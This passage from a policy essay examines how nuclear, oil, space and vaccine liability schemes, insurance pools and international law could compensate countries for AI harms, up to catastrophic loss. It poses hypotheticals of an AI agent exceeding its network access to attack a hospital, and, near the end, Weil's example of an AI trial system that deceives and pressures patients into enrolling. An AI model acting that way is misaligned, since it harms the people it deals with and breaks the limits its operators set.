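*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the nuclear liability model to frontier AI developers. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by the size of the loss, the type of failure or the target, such as a power grid. Developers could still argue that a claimant had failed to limit its own losses, but they could not avoid liability by showing that they had been careful.

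Trout defends the cap, which appears to favour the industry, on the grounds that a company's liability is always limited in practice because it can't pay more than it owns. A company that might owe more in damages than it can pay is called judgment-proof, and it has less reason to prevent an accident. Trout would set the cap well above what developers could pay by themselves and require them to insure up to it. He thinks a cap much higher than about $200 billion would raise premiums and reduce how much AI they build without making them more careful.

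Insurance would also correct for developers' optimism. The developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger, but its yearly premium would depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers, because insurers would lose heavily in an accident and have too few past accidents to rely on statistics. American nuclear insurers employ engineers who inspect plants. The nuclear operators' own safety institute once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by telling the board about warnings he had ignored.

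Insurers do not always behave so well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also reviews cases in which they underpriced policies to win customers, or helped clients avoid lawsuits instead of accidents. Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate, under which one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks only. A developer could not use its own insurer to meet the requirement. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the spread of AI insurance, though a developers' mutual would not obviously bring his employer much business.

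A mutual of AI developers would have far fewer members than the American reactor pool. If five developers promised the $15 billion that 95 reactors promise now, each would owe up to $3 billion, or 15 per cent of its revenue if it earned $20 billion a year. After a reactor accident the other plants can usually go on selling electricity, but a serious AI accident might cut the revenue of all five developers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one flaw could harm thousands of customers on the same day. For the most extreme risks, the paper suggests adding state backstops to the mutual, along with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens.

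### Who is the operator of an AI model?

Channelling liability to the operator works for a nuclear reactor because a regulator has licensed one operator at one site, so everyone knows which company is liable before an accident. An AI model can run in thousands of places at once, under the control of people its developer doesn't know.

If an AI agent shuts down Lowland's hospital and does $10 million of damage, the nuclear rule might not make anyone liable. But a developer that was running the agent itself, as OpenAI was in the Medicare breach, would resemble a nuclear plant operator quite closely. Under strict liability, Lowland would have to show only that the agent caused the damage, and the developer could not avoid paying by showing that it had taken reasonable precautions.

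Suppose a small software firm in Northland rented the model and gave the agent too much access to other people's networks. Trout would still hold the developer liable if the event were serious enough, because the developer can afford insurance and knows the model best. But the software firm would pay nothing for its carelessness. According to Tran, Germany and Austria raised a similar objection when governments drafted the Paris Convention, arguing that making only the operator liable lets negligent suppliers avoid liability. One answer is to let the developer recover money from a firm that ignored the developer's safety instructions. Nuclear operators can recover money from suppliers only in a few circumstances, for example if their contract allows it.

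The nuclear rule fails if a gang uses a downloaded model. The developer can't switch the copy off and may have no income from the model to pay premiums with. Strict liability for every copy would probably stop companies from releasing downloadable models, which would effectively be a ban. Some people would welcome that, but governments that did not want a ban would have to pay these victims from a common fund.

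Tran thinks it may be nearly infeasible to find the right party to hold liable in such a fragmented industry. This is about right for downloaded models but too pessimistic for models that run on a developer's own servers, where the developer can see the traffic and charge for the insurance. She also warns that governments would argue over what counts as an "AI incident", and lawyers would exploit any vague definition. The nuclear treaties also have to define an incident, but that is easier because instruments can detect radiation.

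### An oil fund for the hospital

At $10 million, the attack on the hospital is too small to be one of Trout's critical occurrences. The oil system suits it better. Countries could require AI companies above a certain size to show a certificate of insurance before selling there, as tankers must do in port. Lowland could then claim directly from the insurer, though larger markets would have to impose the rule.

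A common fund would pay when the insurer's limit was too low, or when nobody could find a culprit able to pay. Large buyers of AI services in the member countries would contribute a small share of their spending. If they spent $20 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $20 million, enough for two attacks like this one. AI use can't be measured by the tonne, but the fund would need only invoices to set each contribution, because it would not claim that a contributor's AI, such as a bank's chatbot, had attacked the hospital.

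Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, propose similar schemes modelled on deposit guarantees. These would pay claims that are likely to fail in court, because nobody could have foreseen the harm or because a lawsuit would cost too much. The AI industry would at least partly fund them. They consider strict liability unduly punitive and likely to hold back innovation, so they would leave foreseeable harm to the courts. Their proposal would suit patients in Lowland better than hospitals in Northland, which can afford to sue.

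The fund would still have to decide whether AI was involved. The oil funds pay for spills from unidentified ships, but the claimant must show that the oil came from a tanker. Lowland might know that its hospital's files had been encrypted but never learn whether a person or an AI agent did it. A fund covering all serious cyberattacks would avoid this question, just as payments from the EU fund no longer depend on why a factory closed. It would cost more, and AI companies would object to paying for attacks that didn't involve AI.

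Such a fund is also partly insurance, because buyers in the exposed countries would help finance it. If Northland did not join, its companies would pay only for the certificates and whatever they bought through offices in member countries.

A treaty modeled on the space convention would put the cost on Northland itself. Lowland would only have to prove that the agent came from a company in Northland and did the damage, without showing that Northland had breached a duty. That would be the best legal position for an exposed country. But Lowland's proof would still depend on logs that the company holds, and the Cosmos case suggests that the final sum would come from bargaining.

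The COVAX scheme fits a narrower problem, harm to individual patients from AI tools that donors or companies bring to clinics in poor countries. A levy of ten cents per consultation to fund the scheme would raise $100,000 from a million consultations a year. In a country with an average income of $1,500 a person, the payment for a death under the COVAX formula would be $18,000, so the levy could cover five deaths a year. Doctors would find these claims harder to assess than vaccine claims, because patients who follow bad advice from a chatbot are usually ill already, whereas most people who received a vaccine were healthy.

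### Retraining for the call centres

None of the accident schemes would pay Eastland for its lost exports, because no operator had a failure and the software did what the clients bought it to do. The EU's fund for displaced workers fits best, but it helps the people who lost their jobs rather than replacing the missing $3 billion.

Supporting 140,000 workers at about $4,000 each would cost $560 million, less than a fifth of one year's lost exports. Eastland would have to count the redundancies, which its labour ministry can do, but not establish how many AI caused. A levy of about 0.6 per cent on the $100 billion revenue of Northland's developers would cover this.

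The money would not help the treasury, which would still have lost $360 million a year in taxes. Retraining may also be of little use to a 45-year-old if there are no better jobs to train for. Layoffs are only part of the decline in an industry like Eastland's. Some firms stop hiring, so school-leavers who would once have worked in a call centre never appear in the redundancy figures. The trigger would therefore have to include a fall in total employment in the industry.

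The main obstacle is getting a country to pay. EU members already share a budget, yet they sharply cut the fund's yearly maximum from 2024 when they wanted money for other things. Eastland would first have to persuade Northland to contribute at all.

### Why governments accepted liability

In most of these fields the industry wanted the rules. Private companies had been unwilling to build nuclear reactors while one accident could bankrupt them. The Congressional Research Service describes the limits on liability as crucial to establishing commercial nuclear power in the United States, and the industry still says it needs them. Channelling went further for equipment suppliers by freeing them from victims' lawsuits. Vaccine makers wanted similar protection before they would ship doses. Critics in the United States call the nuclear cap an unjustified subsidy, and it does leave part of the risk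 with the public. In exchange for these protections, victims got a payer who could not avoid paying by denying fault.

When Vanuatu proposed an insurance pool for sea-level rise in 1991, it had no comparable benefit to offer coal and oil companies. They were already operating without a liability cap, and no court was ordering them to pay for rising seas, so a pool would only have added a cost.

The kind of harm mattered too. Strict liability makes the owners of nuclear reactors and oil tankers pay only when something goes wrong, such as a radiation leak or an oil spill. A coal power station damages the climate even when it works perfectly, so making its owner liable would put a price on the industry's normal output, which governments found much harder to accept.

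Governments also signed the nuclear and oil treaties before they knew who would have the next accident. France could be harmed by a German reactor and Germany by a French one, so each gained protection as well as promising to pay. By 1991, everyone in the climate talks already knew which countries had emitted most and which would flood.

AI incidents resemble the nuclear and oil cases in that they are failures, most of the serious ones are still in the future, and insurers could cover many of them. The industry may also come to want a cap on its liability. Trout and colleagues report that insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies and that 60 per cent of business leaders have deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. If developers can't sell to nervous customers without insurance, they might accept strict liability in return for a cap. But they need one less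 than reactor builders did in the 1950s, since they have grown very fast without it.

AI disruption looks more like climate change. Eastland's loss comes from a product that works, and everyone can already see which countries gain and which lose. That is a strong reason to expect governments to resist liability for such losses.

### Rival states and separate treaties

Nuclear law supports Tran's warning that rivalry between the United States and China will make agreement difficult. Even countries that agreed on the principles of nuclear liability kept separate systems under the Paris and Vienna conventions. Until a protocol linked the two, victims in one system had no automatic claim for an accident in the other. Governments adopted that protocol only in 1988, 28 years after the Paris Convention and two years after Chernobyl. China still belongs to neither system. If the United States and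 China each led an AI scheme, Lowland might be covered for damage by one country's models but not the other's.

The space convention is evidence against her view. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted strict and unlimited liability during the Cold War, for a technology at the centre of their rivalry, and China joined later. Each superpower had satellites passing over the other's territory, so each could be the victim. AI agents can now reach into hospitals and power companies in both the United States and China, which gives both governments a similar reason to want a rule about incidents. Lowland could benefit from such a treaty without influencing it, much as Canada benefited from a convention that mainly concerned two larger countries. But neither government would gain similar protection by promising to compensate Eastland for its call centres.

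## Why can catastrophic losses not be compensated afterwards?

Nearly every government accident compensation scheme caps its payments, and an AI catastrophe could cost hundreds of times as much as even the US scheme for nuclear reactor accidents would pay. A larger fund would help only up to a point, because compensation still requires solvent payers, working institutions and living victims.

In the earlier example, an epidemic from an AI-designed pathogen kills a fifth of the people in Northland, where the developer is based, and a fifth of those in Lowland, or 800,000 people. Five obstacles would make it hard to compensate Lowland: the bill is very large, insurance pools fail when everyone claims at once, the epidemic has also harmed the payers, money cannot replace some of what was lost, and the dead cannot be paid.

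### The bill is too large

In his 2025 article on insuring frontier AI, Trout estimated how much private insurers could pay for one disaster. The largest single accident policies cover a few billion dollars, and a company that holds several has at most about $20 billion of cover. In 2026, Trout and colleagues similarly concluded that losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity, and that much larger losses are almost uninsurable.

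A large disaster can cost far more than insurers could pay. In October 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, about half of it lost output and the rest the value they placed on deaths and lasting illness. A $20 billion payout would cover about an eighth of 1 per cent of that. All the spare capital of American property and accident insurers, which Trout puts at about $1.1 trillion, would cover 7 per cent, and they also need that capital to pay claims on every house, car and factory they insure.

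There is no good estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost. Drawing on studies of large cyberattacks, Trout and colleagues suggest that about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years if it set off an economic slowdown. This is a worst-case scenario, not a forecast, but the loss would be far more than insurers could pay.

A $10 trillion bill would bankrupt a company, but a state can also pay out of its future income. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council made it use oil revenue to pay for the damage. Governments, companies and individuals claimed about $352 billion, and a UN commission awarded them about $52 billion. Iraq made the last payment in 2022. The American government collects roughly $5 trillion a year, so it could pay the $10 trillion over forty years by setting aside 5 per cent of its revenue.

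Catastrophic losses are therefore too large for companies and insurers to cover, but perhaps not for the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. Iraq paid compensation because it had lost a war and the Security Council controlled its oil sales, but nobody could impose such terms on either of these countries, since both can veto the Council's decisions.

### When everyone claims at once

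An insurance pool can cover losses that would ruin any single member, provided those losses come at different times. Suppose 100 countries each have a 1 per cent chance every year of losing $10 billion, independently of the others. On average, one country a year suffers the loss. If each country pays an annual premium of $100 million, the pool collects $10 billion a year, enough to cover the average annual loss.

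Savings can cover years that are worse than average. In about 37 years out of 100, no country makes a claim, and in another 37, one country does. A pool that has saved $50 billion can pay five claims in the same year, and it would face six or more only about once in 1,900 years.

Now suppose that a single cause produces all the losses, such as a flaw in an AI model that runs in every member's power grid. Each country's own risk is unchanged, since it still has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $10 billion. But now all the members claim in the same year, on average once a century. The claims total $1 trillion, and that year's premiums cover 1 per cent of them. Each country gets $100 million, which is what it has just paid in. To pay in full, the pool would need to have saved a century of premiums before the disaster.

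The table shows what a pool with $50 billion in hand could pay if the same average losses arrived in different ways.

| How the losses arrive | Bill when they do | Share the pool can pay |
|---|---|---|
| One country at a time | $10 billion | 100% |
| Twenty countries together | $200 billion | 25% |
| All 100 countries together | $1 trillion | 5% |

Insurers use the term accumulation risk for policies that look independent but depend on the same event. The Caribbean pool could pay Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa because most of its other members had no large claim at the time. AI losses are less suitable for pooling because most businesses build on models from a few companies. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at one of those companies, at least for now. Trout writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological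 harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

Financial markets could take on some of the risk. Investors who buy a catastrophe bond put their money into a trust at the start, so it is available if a disaster happens. But these bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance cover, and the world market for all catastrophe bonds is worth tens of billions of dollars, not trillions.

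Many AI harms will not happen at the same time. Separate attacks on hospitals in different countries are close to the first row of the table, and a pool would suit them well. But nobody can be sure in advance which row describes AI, because an insurer learns that its policies share a weakness only when the claims come in.

### The payer is a victim too

The attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, but most of the economic cost came later. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that put the total at about $150 billion in today's money, including $42 billion for property and $14 billion for loss of life. They attribute most of the rest to fear, which changed how people travelled and spent. Insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, so flights and large construction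 projects stopped until the federal government stepped in.

The government could do this because the attacks had left its treasury, banks and courts intact. An AI disaster might damage them. Trout and colleagues report that AI companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the main American share index since the launch of ChatGPT. If investors lost confidence in AI, insurers would lose money on their shares while claims were arriving, even if they had never covered an AI company. The developer's wealth would shrink fastest, because it consists mostly of what investors expect the company to earn. A compensation fund financed by a levy on developers' revenue would lose its income too.

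A catastrophe can also destroy the courts that would award compensation. In 1994 extremists in Rwanda murdered at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days, and most of the country's judges and lawyers died or fled. The prisons later held more than 100,000 suspects, and the government turned to village assemblies to try them. Rwandan courts awarded damages to survivors, but hardly anyone collected them because the killers had no money.

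Even a government guarantee is worthless for the largest disasters. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that governments insure what private companies cannot, but he accepts in a footnote that governments cannot pay either if the risk is existential, meaning that it threatens human extinction or something close to it.

If the epidemic fell well short of causing extinction, Northland might still have money afterwards but prefer to spend it at home. During the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses for their own people. Northland's parliament would receive Lowland's claim when its own voters most needed help, and no treaty has yet made a government put foreigners first in such a crisis.

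### What money cannot replace

If a bank loses its depositors' savings in a cyberattack and then restores their balances, money is clearly the right remedy. In his 1995 essay collection *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, the philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes two senses of "compensation" that explain why such cases are easy and others are not. In the strong sense, compensation lets people go on pursuing the same ends as before. In the weak sense, it gives them other satisfactions instead, which may leave them just as well off overall.

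When a flood washes away a Lowlander's house, the government can compensate her in the strong sense by building her another. If the flood also washes away the island where her parents are buried, the government can give her money for a car, a better school for her children or a larger house. The money may even leave her better off overall, but it cannot let her visit her parents' grave again.

Markets help with compensation only when people can replace what they lost. Goodin thinks we are comfortable compensating someone for a lost car mainly because the owner can use the money to buy another, and only secondarily because the car has a market price. He quotes a vicar who had insured a valuable object for only £2,000 before thieves took it. The vicar had seen no point in insuring it for its full value, because nobody meant to sell it and nobody could replace it.

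Goodin's best evidence comes from a commission that studied sites for a third London airport. It asked residents what price would just compensate them for moving to another area, and 8 per cent said they would not move at any price. Although £5 million would make the owner of a £5,000 house richer, Goodin thinks these people meant that no sum could replace their friends and neighbours, and that they were right.

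Climate change has created the same problem for a whole country. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, has no land more than five metres above sea level. A treaty that came into force in 2024 allows up to 280 Tuvaluans a year to settle in Australia, and both governments agree that Tuvalu will remain a state however much land it loses to the sea. More than four-fifths of the population registered for the first places, offered in 2025. The treaty is generous by the standards of climate diplomacy, but a life in Australia cannot replace what islanders lose if they wanted their grandchildren to grow up in Tuvalu.

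Courts have trouble compensating such losses even when they believe the claimants. In July 2025 Australia's Federal Court dismissed a claim by two elders from the Torres Strait, whose low islands are losing land to the sea. The judge accepted that climate change was damaging the islands, but found that Australian negligence law gave no damages for the loss of the islanders' customs, which depend on particular places such as burial grounds. International law does cover such harm, but the only remedies are money or an apology.

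Goodin concludes that compensation in the strong sense can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable, because the victims have lost nothing that they cannot get back. A government should still pay compensation in the weak sense after a loss, since a poor remedy is better than none, but it may not use the promise of payment to justify causing the loss. For example, if a sniper kills a soldier, the government is right to pay his widow £100,000, but wrong to treat that sum as the price of a soldier when deciding whether to buy flak jackets.

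Judges already follow this reasoning in ordinary cases. If money would be an inadequate remedy for a threatened harm, they may forbid the act beforehand instead of waiting to award damages.

Robert Nozick raised a wider objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked why a society should not let people do anything to one another if they pay full compensation afterwards. One of his answers was that if anyone could lawfully break your arm for a price, even the many people whose arms were never broken would be afraid, but the attacker would compensate only his victim. Another was that full compensation only returns the victim to where he started, so the attacker keeps the whole gain. If the attacker had needed the victim's permission, he might have had to share it.

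Both answers apply to Lowland. Its four million people live with the risk of a man-made epidemic even if one never comes, and no court would award them anything for that. And if Northland's developers could restore everything after an accident, Lowland would be no better off than before, while the developers would keep the profits from years of taking the risk.

Nozick accepted that some risks should be legal. A driver cannot ask permission from everyone he might hit, and banning all such risks would mean banning cars. Goodin similarly concedes that the government might be right to build the airport for other reasons, but says it may not tell the 8 per cent that they have no grounds for complaint because somebody will pay them. Both philosophers show that an offer to pay later is a bad argument for building powerful AI when the possible losses include homelands and lives, though neither shows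 that building it is wrong.

### Nobody can pay the dead

After the September 11 attacks, the American government paid about $7 billion to the families of the dead and the injured. The average award for a death was about $2 million, but awards ranged from $250,000 to more than $7 million, largely because they depended on what each person would have earned. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the scheme, later thought that every family should have received the same amount.

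These payments compensated widows and children for their own losses, but the dead, who lost the most, could not be compensated. In an epidemic that killed a fifth of a population, many entire families would die, leaving no one to claim compensation.

The sums also depend heavily on how a death is valued. At the American average, Lowland's 800,000 dead would justify $1.6 trillion. Under the vaccine scheme's formula of twelve years' average income, they would justify $14 billion if the average income is $1,500. The same dispute arose in the climate talks in the mid-1990s, when economists writing for the IPCC valued a death in a rich country at about fifteen times a death in a poor one. Delegates from developing countries were furious. The economists explained that such figures measure only what people can afford to pay for safety.

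People accept money for risking their lives. If a miner takes $1,000 a year more for a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, economists infer a value of $10 million per life. But hardly anyone would accept $10 million for certain death, whereas the miner agrees to a small risk beforehand and will almost certainly live to spend the money.

Legal damages for killing someone are better understood as deterrence than as compensation. Courts have awarded damages for lost enjoyment of life to people whose brain injuries left them unable to know they had lost anything. Goodin explains these awards by the principle that it should not be cheaper to kill people than to maim them. The money does the victim no good, but the prospect of paying it may make other drivers or hospitals more careful, though only if they would be able to pay.

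### What a developer has to lose

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when he can't. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. In the language of economics, if an accident has probability p, does harm L, and the person responsible has assets A, then:

expected harm = p × L

expected liability = p × A, whenever A is smaller than L

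A developer with $100 billion in assets might run a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer can pay no more than its assets, so its expected liability is only $100 million. Everyone else bears the other 99 per cent of the risk.

A developer that would be liable for only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a safety programme costing $1 billion a year would halve the risk. It would reduce the world's expected harm by $5 billion but the developer's expected liability by only $50 million, so a developer that considered only its own finances would reject it.

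Being unable to pay for all the harm it might cause can also lead a developer to take risks that it should not take at all, however careful it is. If the product that carries the risk earns $3 billion a year, the developer comes out $2.9 billion ahead, while the world is $7 billion worse off. Shavell's example was an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant because it can lose no more than those assets, even if an accident does billions of dollars of damage.

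Strict liability does not solve this problem. Shavell found that poor injurers have a stronger reason to be careful under a negligence rule, where a company that has taken proper care owes nothing. If the law required the safety programme, complying would save the developer its whole expected liability of $100 million, compared with only half under strict liability. The developer would therefore adopt an $80 million programme under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. It would not spend $1 billion under either rule.

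The developer would not choose to insure itself either. Full cover at a fair price would cost $10 billion a year, and $9.9 billion of that would pay for losses that otherwise fall on other people. In Shavell's model, a company that is indifferent to risk buys no insurance if its assets are smaller than the harm it could do. The remedies, such as compulsory insurance and safety rules, therefore have to apply before the accident.

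Governments weaken the incentive further. Trout argues in his paper on uninsurable risks that no government can credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or to refuse relief to disaster victims, so companies can expect taxpayers to cover part of the loss. Lowland fares worst, because the expectation of a rescue makes Northland's developers less careful, and the rescue would mostly go to Northland.

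By 2025 Trout doubted that this was the industry's main problem. He tested developers against a $20 billion liability and found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, but that it would probably bankrupt several start-ups. He was unsure about OpenAI. The start-ups have since become much richer. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg News, reported that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But even if a company could turn a $1.4 trillion valuation entirely into cash, it could pay only 14 per cent of a $10 trillion loss.

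Trout also argues that Shavell's model is too simple, because it considers only the money a company has now. A bankrupt developer would also lose its future profits, and its managers care about other things. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover a major accident. He thinks the race for customers and founders' optimism matter more. A company can increase this year's sales through research that makes its product more reliable, but not through research that prevents a rare catastrophe.

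He is probably right about the motives, but that does not help Lowland. If a developer's managers would ignore a liability they could pay, they are unlikely to take more notice of one they could not. Fear for their own lives may restrain them more, since a global epidemic would reach them too. But a manager who considers only his own life and his company's prospects still ignores almost everyone who would die.

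### What survivors can recover

Most catastrophes leave survivors, and money can still help them. In 1998 Rwanda's government set up a fund for survivors of the genocide and gave it about 5 per cent of the state's revenue, which paid for school fees, medical care and houses. None of this restored anyone's family, so in Goodin's terms it was mostly weak compensation. But an orphaned teenager who could finish school was far better off than one who could not.

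States have also recovered from enormous losses. Britain came out of the Second World War with a public debt of about two and a half times its national income, and paid it down over decades. Borrowing lets a country spread the cost of a disaster over people who were children or not yet born when it happened. The United States gave western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1951, and by 1951 output there was well above its pre-war level, even though no insurance pool had saved up for the war.

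These recoveries depended on help from countries that had escaped the damage. American factories were intact after the war and could supply machines and food, and Rwanda could receive foreign aid because the killing had not spread to the donors. If every large economy suffers at once, each can still rebuild with its own labour, but no other country can lend or give it more. Poor countries would then do worst. The International Monetary Fund estimates that in 2020 rich countries spent well over 10 per cent of their national income on emergency support, while the poorest managed only a few per cent because they could not borrow as cheaply.

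A country that rebuilds with its survivors' taxes has absorbed the loss rather than been compensated for it. Most of the people who repaid Britain's war debt, for example, were British.

Some researchers reject the premise because they think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Trout acknowledges that experts have little consensus. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding forecasting records, was 0.38 per cent. Both figures predate the current generation of models, and no one has a track record of predicting extinctions.

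If the sceptics are right, the case for spending on prevention is much weaker. Suppose the developer's chance of causing the $10 trillion loss is 1 in 100,000 a year, not 1 in 1,000. The expected harm falls to $100 million a year, and a programme that costs $1 billion to halve it would be a waste of money. But the developer's expected liability also falls, to $1 million, so it still bears 1 per cent of the expected harm. That share depends on the size of the loss relative to the developer's assets, not on its probability. Sceptics can therefore reasonably worry less about an AI catastrophe, but they have no more reason than pessimists to expect compensation if one happened.

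### Where the line falls

Whether a loss can be compensated depends on who is left to pay and on what the victims have lost, so no single sum of money marks the point where compensation becomes impossible.

| Loss | Who could pay | What money could restore |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million attack on Lowland's hospital | The developer or its insurer | Nearly everything, unless patients died |
| $15 billion failure of payment systems in several countries | Insurers, close to their limit | Nearly everything |
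| $500 billion epidemic confined to Lowland's region | Intact states, over decades, if they chose to | Hospitals, schools and survivors' incomes |
| $10 trillion epidemic that kills a fifth of every country | No outsider | What survivors can rebuild for themselves |
| Human extinction | Nobody | Nothing |

Private insurance can cover losses up to roughly the second row, and the $15 billion loss is easy to compensate because it is purely financial. In the third row, a wealthy state could pay for far more than insurers could, but most of what it bought would be weak compensation, and Lowland would depend on that state's generosity. From the fourth row on, a treaty's liability rules make no difference.

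The last column can also matter more than the size of the bill. The parents of a child who died in the hospital attack have suffered a loss as irreparable as any further down the table, even though the developer could pay the $10 million out of a day's revenue. Insurers and courts pay relatives for such deaths every day, and most people accept this because the deaths are few and somebody is usually trying to prevent the next one.

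A small country also reaches the line sooner. If the average Lowlander earns $1,500 a year, Lowland's national income is $6 billion. A loss of $5 billion would take most of a year's income, and Lowland could not borrow that much or raise it in taxes. Lowland therefore needs an outside payer for accidents that Northland could cover from its ordinary budget.

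## What could exposed countries be given before a catastrophe?

Nobody could compensate Lowland for an epidemic that killed a fifth of its people, so anything other countries want to give it has to come before the epidemic. They could give it a legal right to a warning, or charge developers for the risk before it causes harm. They could also give it money, for smaller disasters or for living with the risk. Rights and charges may make the epidemic less likely, but money alone usually won't, because it gives Northland's developers no reason to change what they do.

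### The right to a warning

The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body of lawyers that drafts rules for states, preferred prevention because compensation often cannot restore what an accident destroyed. It built on an older rule, which arbitrators applied in 1941 after fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farms in the United States. Under that rule, no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause significant injury in another state. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that states must try to prevent such harm but are not required to succeed.

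The Commission turned the rule into a procedure in the *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001). The articles apply to likely harm and also to a low probability of disastrous harm. Suppose a developer in Northland wants to train a model that might help someone design a pathogen. Northland would have to require a permit and assess the danger to other countries. If the assessment showed a significant risk to Lowland, Northland would send Lowland the findings and the technical information behind them, then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to grant the permit.

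If Northland sent nothing, Lowland could ask for talks in writing, giving documented reasons for its worry. During the talks, if Lowland asked, Northland would have to arrange feasible safety measures and, where appropriate, suspend the work for a reasonable time. Lowlanders could also use Northland's courts on the same terms as Northlanders.

That is a lot for a ministry that has never seen a developer's safety tests, but it does not include a veto. If the talks fail, Northland can go ahead as long as it takes Lowland's interests into account. It may also withhold industrial secrets and anything vital to national security, which for a frontier model could be most of what Lowland wants to read. If they still disagree after six months, Lowland can insist on a fact-finding commission, whose report Northland must consider in good faith.

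The procedure also fits AI imperfectly. The articles cover only harm through "physical consequences", so they would include an epidemic but not Eastland's lost exports, and lawyers could argue for years over whether they cover damage to a hospital's computers. They seem to have been written for projects such as a dam or a chemical plant, which put a few neighbours at risk. A dangerous model would put nearly every country at risk, and Northland would have to wait for all their replies. Governments had concluded no treaty based on the articles by 2015, according to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015), and have concluded none since.

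### Must states already regulate AI?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, even without a treaty, because AI might cause human extinction.

The paper starts from the precautionary principle, under which a state may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, made the same argument in the climate talks in February 1991: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The paper then turns to the right to life. Human rights courts have held that a state must protect people from dangerous activities even if a private company runs them, and the paper extends this to dangers that begin on a state's territory and kill people elsewhere. Northland would therefore have to assess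 the risk and make rules for licensing, operating, securing and supervising AI. The companies have no duties under human rights law.

Critics object that AI's benefits are certain and its dangers speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate the odds.

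Courts have been less definite about precaution. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a general principle of law, and in 2010 the World Court declined to let it reverse the burden of proof. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, points out that the 2025 climate opinion requires stricter care as harm becomes more likely or more serious, which helps the professors' case.

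One of their human rights cases is less helpful than it looks. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee considered a complaint by Torres Strait islanders that rising seas would threaten their lives in 10 to 15 years. It found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act, and Northland could make the same argument about AI.

They argue convincingly that Northland must study the risk and supervise its developers, but they leave the content of the rules to others. A government with a testing agency and a reporting law could plausibly claim to have done enough.

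Lowland would also have trouble finding a tribunal with jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues recommend human rights bodies because many can hear complaints. But the United States has not accepted individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee or the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court, and China has never ratified the treaty that the Committee supervises. Lowlanders might find it easier to sue their own government for failing to protect them. Even a tribunal with jurisdiction may order very little. In 2001 Ireland tried to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, and the law of the sea tribunal let the plant go ahead but told the two governments to exchange information about its risks.

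Northland's responsibility may also depend on what it knows. A UN expert group said in 2021 that a state should act against harmful computer activity on its territory once it learns of the activity or another state notifies it in good faith. The group did not expect states to monitor everything, and UNIDIR reports that governments still disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace at all. The International Law Commission took up the general question in 2025 and received a first report in April 2026. Meanwhile, a Northland law requiring developers to report dangerous incidents would help Lowland more than most treaty clauses, because Northland could no longer say it hadn't known about them.

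### Damages for a near miss

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has little financial reason to prevent one, which is called the judgment-proof problem. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes collecting the money earlier through punitive damages, which courts add to compensation for the victim's actual loss in order to punish or deter. Courts would award them when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have gone much worse.

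His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. The company is lucky that the system's faults showed up in a case where a court can still award compensation. The patients would receive their own damages plus an additional sum for the catastrophe that the company had risked.

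Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

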